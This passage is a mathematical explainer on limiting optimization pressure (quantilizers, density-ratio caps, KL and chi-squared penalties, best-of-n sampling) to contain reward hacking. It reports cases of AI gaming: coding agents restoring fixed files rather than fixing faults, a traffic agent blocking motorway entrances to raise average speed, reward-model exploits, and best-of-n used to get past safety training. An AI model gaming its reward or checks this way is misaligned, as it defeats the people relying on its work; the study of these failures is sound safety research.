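The most recent evidence concerns best-of-n sampling, a related method that draws several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested it on language-model agents doing computing tasks. A judge model examined 2,300 successful attempts and labelled 17 as cheating. In three of the 17, the agent restored the corrected version of a file from the project's history instead of fixing the fault. Agents did not cheat significantly more under any best-of-n setting than under its baseline.

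That is mildly encouraging for gentle selection, but the judge checked only for cheating, and only in attempts that had passed. It would not have flagged an agent that passed honestly but did other damage along the way.

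## How does the cap compare with KL and chi-squared penalties?

Developers who train language models also limit how far selection can move an agent from a trusted starting point, but they seldom cap the density ratio. They start with a base model that predicts text, train a reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, and then adjust the base model so that its replies score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The learned reward is a proxy utility U, and the base model supplies P, a distribution over replies. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, point out that the learned reward always contains some error, so developers penalize the trained model for drifting from the base model. If Q is the trained model's distribution, they maximize

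E_Q[U] − β × KL(Q, P)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P.

KL is the average of the natural log of the density ratio r(a) = Q(a)/P(a) over the actions the agent takes. Chi-squared divergence, which some researchers propose instead, is the average of r(a) over those actions, minus 1. The max-divergence is the log of the largest ratio. All three are zero for an imitator and infinite for an agent that takes an action with P(a) = 0.

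*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the cap, KL and chi-squared as part of one family, the Rényi divergences. KL has order 1, the logarithm of 1 plus chi-squared has order 2, and the max-divergence, which the cap limits, has infinite order. The value never falls as the order rises, so an agent whose ratios never exceed 100 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 99 and a KL of at most log 100, or about 4.6. A 0.01-quantilizer reaches all these limits if its slice doesn't split an action, because every action it takes then has a ratio of 100. But an agent with a KL of 4.6 can have ratios far above 100.

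### An event with a one-in-a-million chance

Suppose an agent wants to raise an event's probability from p under P to x. It does this with the least divergence by scaling down the probability of everything else in proportion. The chi-squared divergence is then (x − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and the KL divergence is x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p)). For each divergence, the table gives the largest x that keeps it no greater than a 0.01-quantilizer's.

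| Probability under P | Ratio at most 100 | Chi-squared at most 99 | KL at most 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000000001 | 0.00001 | 0.18 |

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 0.38 takes a density ratio of about 380,000, but KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 12.8. Multiplying the logarithm by the new probability, 0.38, gives 4.9, and the reduced probability of everything else subtracts 0.3, so the KL divergence is about 4.6 nats. If the event were a million times rarer, the same KL limit would still permit a probability about half as large.

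*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) explains why the divergences differ here. Rényi divergences depend on P and Q only through how often the density ratio exceeds each level, and limiting how often the ratio is large gives control over rare events.

These probabilities are worst cases. An agent would use its whole allowance on one rare event only if it scored that event highly enough to make this better than any other use of the allowance.

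### What each limit assumes about the hidden cost

The 1/q bound needs only the mean of the hidden cost. An adversary with a budget of k can put a cost of k/p on an event of probability p. When p is one in a million, the agent's expected cost can reach about 380,000k under a limit on KL and about 10,000k under a limit on chi-squared. Both figures grow without bound as p shrinks, so people who limit either divergence have to know more about the cost than its mean.

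For chi-squared, they need its variance. Because the ratios average 1 under P, the rise in expected cost equals the average under P of (r(a) − 1) × (c(a) − m), where m is the mean cost. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares. Here these are the square root of the chi-squared divergence and the standard deviation of the cost, so

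E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] + (standard deviation of c) × √(chi-squared)

For KL, they need an exponential average of the cost. For any β above zero,

E_Q[c] ≤ β × KL + β × log E_P[exp(c/β)]

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Multiplying each P(a) by exp(c(a)/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives a new distribution. The KL of Q from this distribution is KL(Q, P) − E_Q[c]/β + log E_P[exp(c/β)], and the inequality follows because a KL is never negative. Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, use a single formula to derive the best inequalities of this kind for a wide class of divergences.

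Subtracting the right-hand side of the KL inequality from E_Q[U] gives a guaranteed value of E_Q[U] − β × KL, minus a term that doesn't depend on the agent. A developer who uses the usual training objective, reward minus a KL penalty, is therefore maximizing a guarantee, just as a quantilizer does in Taylor's game. But this guarantee covers only hidden costs whose exponential average is finite, and β has to match the size of those costs.

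By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α between 1 (KL) and infinity (the cap) gives a guarantee if the cost raised to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite average. That power is 3 at order 1.5 and 2 at order 2, and it approaches 1 as the order grows, so higher orders need weaker assumptions about the cost.

The next table shows the highest expected cost under each limit, again set at a 0.01-quantilizer's values.

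| Hidden cost under P | Ratio cap | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 2.67 | 2.75 | 3.03 |
| The running example, with mean 0.79 | 71 | 161 | 374 |
| One million on a one-in-a-million event | 100 | about 10,000 | about 380,000 |

The choice of divergence matters in the running example because one action in a thousand accounts for most of the cost. It would hardly matter if costs were normally distributed.

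Unlike the 1/q bound, the variance and exponential bounds also hold when some hidden costs are negative. Someone who can defend a figure for the standard deviation of the hidden effects doesn't need a separate limit b on the hidden benefits.

### How each agent treats an outlier

The best agent under each limit can be described by how the density ratio depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any order α above 1, the ratio is proportional to

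(U(a) − t)+ raised to the power 1/(α − 1)

where t is a threshold that uses up the allowance. At order 2 this is a straight line that starts at the threshold, which matches the agent that Diffractor found for a limit on the average squared error. As the order grows, the power approaches zero and the line becomes the quantilizer's step. With KL the ratio is proportional to exp(U(a)/β), and no action in the support is cut off entirely.

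Suppose three equally likely actions score 10, 11 and 20, all three fall inside the quantilizer's slice, the chi-squared threshold is 9, and β = 1. The quantilizer gives them equal probability. The chi-squared agent gives them relative weights of 1, 2 and 11, and the KL agent 1, 2.7 and about 22,000. If an error raised the top score from 20 to 2,000, the quantilizer's probabilities would not change, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

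The exponential can outweigh a very small base probability. If every other action scores 0, a KL agent with β = 1 takes a one-in-a-million action that scores 20 about 99.8 per cent of the time. The penalty sets no fixed limit on divergence, so a high enough score can justify any amount of it.

This difference favours the quantilizer when extreme scores are mistakes, but when they are accurate, the quantilizer ignores useful information. For example, a trader should take a real chance of a thousandfold profit far more often than a trade that earns slightly more than usual, but the quantilizer treats the two alike.

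### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a KL penalty can protect against errors in a learned reward. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, which is the hidden cost here. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

If the score is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some agent reaches the target average score within that limit. The proof constructs one by raising the probability of a score above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds about c or more to the average score, while the agent's KL divergence from the base model shrinks to zero as t grows.

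For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above a million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸. An agent that raises this probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to its average score, at a KL of about 0.0003. A higher average score does not imply a higher V, so the agent may be no better than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

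A chi-squared limit rules out this agent, whose divergence is about 100 million, but it fails for even heavier tails. If the probability of a score above t is 1/t^1.5, scores have a finite mean but infinite variance. An agent can then raise the probability of scores above a trillion from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹¹, which adds at least 10 to the average at a chi-squared divergence of only 0.0001. A ratio cap of 100 limits that probability to 10⁻¹⁶, which adds about 0.0003 to the average.

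Research on distributional robustness similarly advises matching the divergence to the tail. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) pairs KL with light-tailed distributions and a family that includes chi-squared with heavy-tailed ones. *What's in a ball?* (2015) adds that even a light-tailed reference model usually has heavy-tailed neighbours within a small KL distance. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) shows that chi-squared sets also inflate worst-case CVaR, and proposes divergences that grow faster than any power of the ratio, which exclude heavier tails. Under a cap, the extreme case, every tail probability under Q is at most 1/q times the one under P, so an agent can't have a heavier tail than people do.

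But a cap doesn't guarantee a gain in true value. In the earlier example with rare large errors, the gain disappeared at small q. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result for an agent that samples from P among the actions that score above a threshold. This agent, which they suggest could model a satisficer, is also a quantilizer. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected actions approaches that of the base model as the threshold rises.

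Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, one action in a thousand has a score inflated by an error, and the chance that this error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer gains about 2.6 standard deviations of true value, almost as much as it would with a score that had no errors. At q = 10⁻⁶, nearly every action in the slice is there because of an error above about 9, and the gain is about 0.3. At q = 10⁻⁹, the gain is about 0.03. The expected hidden cost at q = 10⁻⁶ is about 15, far below the 1/q bound of 1,500.

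If errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, true value grows without limit as the threshold rises or the KL penalty weakens. Light tails are not enough without independence. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, but the highest scores all go to mediocre actions with large errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting true value at 0. It should be 1, because an action with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. With either limit, harder selection eventually loses almost all of what it gained.

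Real reward models look light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores for the chat model's text were close to normal. One reward model gave an ambiguous result on random tokens, but random tokens poorly represent the text a language model writes.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences that fool the reward model. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would give an agent a KL of 13.35, while raising its average reward by only about 0.02. This is some evidence against exploits that gain a lot of reward at low KL, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. It also doesn't show whether the reward model's errors depend on the true value. Gao and colleagues (2023) had found that true performance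 falls when RLHF optimizes the reward model too far, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that setting do depend on the true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

A bounded reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that replaces the score with the estimated probability that people would prefer a reply to a reference reply. This probability can't exceed 1. The method suits chat replies better than trading, because financial returns are heavy-tailed and clipping profits would remove an agent's incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

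### Chi-squared penalties in practice

The variance version of the argument has had the most testing. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a score a good proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. The correlation can break down anywhere else. With both rewards measured in standard deviations from their means under the base policy, and a correlation of ρ, they prove that

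gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − ρ²) × √(chi-squared))/ρ

The proxy is ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). The remainder acts as a hidden cost, and Cauchy–Schwarz limits how much it can contribute to the proxy's gain.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace this bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have the stated correlation. If g is the gain in proxy, the worst gain in true reward is

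ρ × g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(chi-squared − g²)

We can apply both results to a quantilizer, whose chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. With normal scores and a correlation of 0.9, the exact worst gain is about 0.64 standard deviations at q = 0.2, 0.52 at q = 0.1 and −1.8 at q = 0.01. The looser bound gives 0.59, 0.50 and −1.9. Even a correlation of 0.9 therefore doesn't guarantee that a 0.01-quantilizer will do better than the people it imitates.

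Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in five settings, each with a proxy that an unrestricted agent exploits. For example, the traffic controller, whose proxy was average speed, learned to block motorway entrances so that the cars already on the road could go faster. The usual KL penalty compares the agent's choices with the base policy's in each situation. The researchers also tried penalties that compare occupancy, meaning how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty strength, and higher is better.

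| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chat replies (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as choices | 16.94 |

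Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse seen without one. Penalizing occupancy instead of choices made the most difference in insulin dosing. Chi-squared was clearly better than KL only in the tomato task. In chat, its lead of 0.13 was smaller than the spread of 0.27 across the KL runs. When the penalty covered situations but not actions, KL had the better median in traffic and pandemic policy, although its traffic results varied enormously between runs.

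The researchers chose the best penalty strength using the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that this isn't possible in practice, because nobody knows the true reward during training. For chat, the "true" reward was only a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues list quantilizers among the alternatives to their method but didn't test one.

Liu and colleagues trained agents against their exact worst case in the same five settings. These agents had the best worst-case reward in the four settings that the main results cover, and were competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is unsurprising because the agents were trained for it, at a correlation chosen to make worst-case reward as high as possible.

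Their more useful finding concerns how to estimate the density ratio that the methods need. A separate network estimates it by learning to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. In the original method this network got little training, and the agents still visited situations that the base policy never reached. More training greatly reduced these visits. In two settings the network flagged no such visits, and the researchers can't tell whether there were none or the network missed them.

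Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak to prevent overfitting when a model is trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. They replace KL with chi-squared through a one-line change to the standard Direct Preference Optimization method, and prove guarantees for the modified method.

### Higher orders against heavy tails

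To address the heavy-tail problem, Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average score finite for tails somewhat heavier than exponential. Their assumption excludes power laws such as 1/t³, and the theorem limits how far the score can be inflated but doesn't guarantee any gain in true value.

To test this, they trained a small language model with a small reward model and scored its outputs with a stronger reward model. They made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising their absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising as the model moved away from the base model, but the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. With penalties of order 2 to 10, that score rose and levelled off.

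They found the same pattern with a policy trained to produce token sequences that exploit a reward model. The training reward and a separate judge's score diverged under KL but stayed close at orders 2 and 4.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers kept β at 1 throughout, but the divergence never falls as the order rises, so the same β is a stricter penalty at a higher order. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse. They also didn't test infinite order, which corresponds to the quantilizer's cap. Their transformation keeps the ranking of the replies, so a quantilizer with a fixed base model would have behaved identically at every power.

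### The case for KL

KL remains standard partly because engineers can measure it. A language model computes the probability of every word it writes, so averaging the log ratio over a batch of replies gives a good estimate. Chi-squared and the largest ratio depend on events that may never appear in the batch. Suppose an agent has raised the probability of an event from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The event has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 sampled replies. It adds only 0.00016 to the KL, so an estimate that misses it is still accurate. But it adds 100 to the chi-squared divergence, and its density ratio is 10 million. Because KL gives so little weight to rare events, it is easy to estimate but gives little protection against rare harms.

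Hidden costs may also be light-tailed, in which case a KL limit gives adequate protection. In the normal case above, the KL limit allowed a cost of 3.03 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 under the cap. The reward models examined so far are consistent with light tails, but nobody has measured the tails of the real hidden costs.

KL penalties do help in training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that agents trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Retraining the reward model to give cautious estimates made the penalty unnecessary. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate worked better than a KL penalty. Both methods reduce error in the reward estimates, so developers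 could combine them with the cap or either penalty.

A cap is hard to enforce during training, because the model's probabilities change at every step and nobody can list all the replies it might give. Selecting among samples from an unchanged base model avoids this problem because the selection rule limits the density ratio.

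## Does best-of-n sampling obey the same bound?

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from an unchanged base model, obeys the quantilizer's bound with n in place of 1/q. Its expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the base model.

To see this, suppose that scores are continuous, and let u be an action's percentile, the share of P that scores below it. All n draws fall below percentile u with probability uⁿ, so the best draw has density n × uⁿ⁻¹ at u. A single draw from P has density 1 there, so the density ratio is also n × uⁿ⁻¹. It rises with u and reaches n only at u = 1.

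A model can give the same reply in more than one draw. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact probabilities for this case in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. If F is the probability that a draw scores no higher than reply a, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower, best-of-n returns a with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. Since F − G = P(a), and Fⁿ − Gⁿ is at most n × (F − G), best-of-n still makes a reply at most n times as likely as a single draw does.

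The cap holds for any rule that draws from P and returns one of its draws, not only for picking the highest score. Such a rule can return a only if a comes up, and the probability of that is at most the average number of times a comes up, which is P(a) times the average number of draws. The density ratio therefore never exceeds the average number of draws. If a developer draws at most 100 samples per answer, the ratio is at most 100, even if someone tampers with the reward model.

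Best-of-n also has a version of the CVaR bound. The returned draw costs no more than the most costly of the n draws, so the expected hidden cost is at most the expected maximum of n costs under P. In the running example, with 1,000 actions and n = 100, the expected maximum is 63.8, compared with 71 for the CVaR at level 0.01 and 79 for n times the mean cost.

### Best-of-100 and the 0.01-quantilizer

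| | Best-of-100 | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Mean percentile of the score | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Mean score if scores are normal, in standard deviations | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 99 |
| KL divergence | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Because the caps are equal, the cost budget k alone gives both methods the same guarantee, 100k. The quantilizer makes better use of the cap because it always picks from the top 1 per cent, whereas best-of-100 returns an action from outside it about 37 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 2/101 has the same mean percentile as best-of-100 but a cap of only 50.5, so its worst-case cost is about half as large.

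Best-of-100 is connected to q = 2/101 because it is a quantilizer whose slice changes from one run to the next and has an average size of 2/101. Given the second-best draw, the best draw is a random sample from everything in P that scores higher, so the slice begins at the second-best draw.

Best-of-100 benefits from its lower divergences when people know more about the hidden cost than its mean. If they know its standard deviation, the chi-squared bound from the previous section allows the mean cost to rise by up to 7 standard deviations for best-of-100 and 10 for the quantilizer. To match best-of-100's KL, a quantilizer would need q of about 0.027, and its mean percentile would drop to 0.987. Beirami and colleagues find the same advantage when they compare the two methods by win rate, the chance that a selected reply beats an ordinary one, which equals the mean percentile. They also show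 that the usual formula for best-of-n's KL, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper limit when replies can repeat.

The quantilizer makes a harmful action 100 times as likely wherever it ranks in the top 1 per cent. Best-of-100 makes it almost 100 times as likely at the very top, but only 37 times as likely at the 99th percentile.

### Running a quantilizer by sampling

To run a quantilizer on a language model, a developer can draw N replies, keep the m with the highest scores and return one of those at random. The cap of N/m on the density ratio holds exactly for every finite N. Each draw equals a given reply a with probability P(a), the model's own probability of producing it. If it does, the rule returns that draw with probability at most 1/m, because the draw is either outside the top m or one of m equally likely choices. Summing over the N draws, the rule returns a with probability at most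 N × P(a)/m.

The proof never uses the true 99th percentile, so a small sample can't break the cap by estimating that percentile badly. It only makes the selection less efficient:

| Draws N | Kept m | Cap | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.9901 |
| 200 | 2 | 100 | 0.9925 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.9945 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.9949 |

The first row is best-of-100. Most of the possible improvement comes by N = 1,000, where the rule keeps ten answers. A developer who needs ten answers to the same question can return all of them, which takes 100 draws per answer. Each answer on its own respects the cap, although the ten are not independent.

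A developer who already knows the score at the edge of the slice can do better than best-of-n by drawing until a reply reaches it. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a share w of the base model's replies reach the threshold, this is exactly a quantilizer with q = w. It takes 1/w draws on average, so with w = 0.01 it reaches a mean percentile of 0.995 for the same 100 draws as best-of-100. If the threshold is too high for an unusual question and only one reply in 500 reaches it, the cap on the density ratio rises to 500. Limiting the number of draws prevents this, since the ratio can't exceed the average number of draws.

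By the same argument, a rule that selects from an unchanged P can reach a ratio of 1/q only if it makes at least 1/q draws on average, and rewind-and-repeat meets that minimum. An average of 1/q draws gives the developer log2(1/q) bits of selection, one for each halving that Gillen counts, which is 6.6 bits for 100 draws, 10 for about 1,000 and 20 for about a million.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, concludes that this probably takes too much compute to compete with using a larger model trained for longer. A commenter replies that training a student model on the selected answers might avoid the extra compute. Developers do train models on best-of-n output, but a student copies its teacher imperfectly, so it could make some reply more than n times as likely as the base model does. Repeated sampling enforces that cap on every answer, which is part of why it takes so much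 compute.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n also draws n candidates but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × U). At λ = 0 it samples from the base model, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its distribution approaches that of the KL agent from the previous section, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 2, the KL gap at n = 100 is at most 0.014.

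If scores lie between 0 and R, no candidate's share of the choice can exceed 1/(1 + (n − 1) × exp(−λR)). Multiplying by n gives a cap on the density ratio:

n/(1 + (n − 1) × exp(−λR))

With n = 100, R = 1 and λ = 2, the cap is about 7 instead of 100. It never exceeds exp(λR), about 7.4 here, however many candidates are drawn. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives the logarithm of this cap as a limit on KL. The cap itself limits the largest ratio, which is a stronger guarantee and covers any non-negative cost with a known mean.

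Another variant randomizes the number of draws. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set n to 1 plus a Poisson random number with mean μ, then run best-of-n. The density ratio at percentile u is (μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1)), which is at most μ + 1, the average number of draws. For uniformly distributed scores, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score.

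### Measurements with imperfect reward models

The standard experiment on selecting too hard is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then selected replies by proxy score and measured the gold score.

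The gold score rose and then fell, following d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the result well when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher peaks.

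The hidden cost here is the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, although no simple formula fitted them well. If that trend holds, the gap grows no faster than d², which is the KL. From n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 the KL rises from 5.9 to 10, so the gap grows by at most about 70 per cent, while the cap grows sixtyfold.

Light-tailed errors would produce this pattern. If errors were normal with mean zero, the largest of 60,000 would average about 4.3 standard deviations, and no rule for selecting among them could have a higher average error. The bound from the cap, counting only errors that overstate the true value, would be about 24,000 standard deviations.

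Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how hard a developer should select with a given amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The highest gold score across all n grew like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fitted only slightly better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but both fitted far better than the square root of M (0.803). Replacing best-of-n with the KL agent gave nearly the same results.

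Their theory explains why more selection stops helping. If true scores are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL and p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data become the tighter limit at a KL of about 6.4, or roughly best-of-1,600. Beyond that point, selecting harder raises the cap on hidden cost without raising the limit on the gain. A developer with more data can justify a smaller q, but the extra gain is small.

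Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true score changes direction at most once as n grows, so a developer who can measure true quality on a sample can look for the peak. They tested this on 60,000 replies to a single prompt, using a proxy that equalled the true score except at the top, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the proxy was wrong only in the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ scored about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. With some of these, the true score also rose and then fell as n grew. When a proxy was always at odds with the true score, the best choice was to use the base model unchanged. Their tuning method needs true scores, so it can't help with a harm that those scores also omit.

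*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems, where answers are easy to check, rises and then falls as n grows. Accuracy kept improving with n when the selection rule penalized replies unlike those the base model typically writes.

### How close harm came to the factor n

Most of these experiments measure quality, where a bad reply is only somewhat worse than a good one. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) count harmful events instead in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They ran a robot-control model on 60 simulated tasks with rules about how to grip objects and what to avoid touching. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a simulator scored them for progress and safety, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. They then introduced three kinds of error into the simulator.

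Across all the tasks, the share of episodes with a violation fell slightly, from 10.3 per cent without selection to 9.1 per cent with 75 candidates. With an accurate simulator it fell to 4.5 per cent, so the simulator's errors removed most of the possible safety gain but did not make the robot more dangerous on average. Some tasks went much worse. In one that involved placing a banana, violations rose from 4 of 10 episodes with 5 candidates to 8 of 10 with 50, though the researchers highlighted this task because it showed the effect.

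Their closest measure of hidden cost is the number of unsafe choices that the simulator had predicted to be safe. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, this number rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, a factor of 1.7, while the cap on each choice rose by a factor of 15. Under the other two kinds of error, the number of these unsafe choices nearly tripled.

Soft selection reduced violations modestly. With 75 candidates and the best of four settings, they fell from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent under one kind of error, from 9.5 to 7.2 under another and from 9.8 to 8.2 under the third. These figures overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best setting using the same episodes they report, and the best setting differed between kinds of error.

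In all these measurements, the harm rate stayed far below n times its baseline, but it could not have come close to that limit. About one unsteered episode in ten already had a violation, so the rate could rise at most tenfold. The factor n matters for harms that are rare under P and rank near the top of the score. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is dangerous and the score ranks it above every other reply. Best-of-100 then returns it with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.00995, which is 99.5 times the original rate.

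An attacker can create this situation by choosing a score that rewards harmful replies. Beirami and colleagues note that researchers have used best-of-n to get past the safety training of language models, and that their results help explain why it works. In ordinary use, a score would favour a rare harm only by accident, and detecting this in an experiment would take many thousands of samples per question.

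## What happens to the bound over many steps?

Best-of-100 makes no single answer more than 100 times as likely as the base model does. If an agent makes fifty choices in a row this way, the cap applies to each one. The effect on hidden cost depends on whether each choice causes harm separately or the harm comes from the choices combined.

### Costs that add up

Suppose the trading agent picks one of the 1,000 actions in the running example each day, and the harm it does that day depends only on that day's action. With q = 0.01, its expected hidden cost is at most 79 a day. Over a year of 250 trading days, the expected cost is 197.5 for human traders and at most 19,750 for the agent, so the bound is still 100 times the human cost. The CVaR bound of 71 a day adds up in the same way, to 17,750. Taylor considered this kind of case, where an agent plays a series of independent games and its scores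 and costs add up.

The agent can be 100²⁵⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, times as likely as human traders to take some sequences of 250 actions. This doesn't affect the bound, because no cost depends on the sequence.

The total risk grows with the number of days. If human traders have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, a 0.01-quantilizer's daily chance can reach one in 10,000. Over a year of 250 trading days, the total can reach about 2.5 per cent, so a q that seems safe for one decision may be too small for a year of daily decisions.

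The sum is also valid only if the agent's actions don't change the situations it meets later. A trader who borrows heavily on Monday makes an ordinary order on Tuesday more dangerous, so Tuesday's harm depends on both choices.

### Harm that takes a sequence

Suppose a trading day has ten hours, and in each hour human traders sell a particular share with probability 0.1, independently of the other hours. One sale is harmless, but ten in a row use up the buyers and crash the market. Human traders cause a crash with probability 10⁻¹⁰ a day, or about once in 40 million years.

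Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer makes a new choice every hour. Its score counts the money raised and ignores the effect on the market, so selling always ranks highest. Selling makes up exactly the top tenth of the base distribution, so the agent sells every hour and crashes the market every day. The density ratio each hour is 10, the most the cap allows, but over the day's ten choices the ratios multiply to ten billion. Someone who checked the orders one at a time would find only orders that people also place.

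When decisions are independent and a harm depends on m of them, the agent can make the harm at most (1/q)^m times as likely as it is under the base distribution. When costs add up day by day, each day's cost depends on one decision, so m = 1. If two sales were enough to crash the market, the factor would be 100 for q = 0.1.

The factor is largest for sequences that people almost never complete, even though they often take each step. Suppose people who have sold once sell again in the next hour with probability 0.9. Ten sales in a row then have a probability of about 3.9 per cent under P, so no agent can make them more than 26 times as likely. But at that rate human traders would crash the market about once a month, so the cost budget would not be small.

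Best-of-n sampling at every turn compounds in the same way. With four candidates a turn, an agent that takes 50 turns can make a sequence up to 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely as it would be without selection. It gets near this limit only if its score favours the same harmful sequence at almost every turn. The study of turn-level sampling described earlier found no significant rise in cheating.

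### One cap for the whole sequence

The cap can instead apply to the density ratio of the whole sequence. A total cap of 100 spread evenly over fifty steps allows a factor of 100^(1/50), or about 1.10, per step, so the agent discards only the worst 9 per cent of its options each time. Under the same total cap, the agent could instead rank complete sequences by total score and sample from the top 1 per cent. The table compares these rules for independent steps with normally distributed scores. Gains are in standard deviations of one step's score.

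| Rule | Cap on any sequence | Expected gain over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% at every step | 10¹⁰⁰ | 133 |
| Top 1% of whole sequences | 100 | 18.8 |
| Top 91% at every step | 100 | 8.8 |
| Imitation | 1 | 0 |

The two rules with a cap of 100 both sample from 1 per cent of all sequences, weighted as under P. One picks the sequences with no bad step. The other picks those with the highest totals, so it has to score higher.

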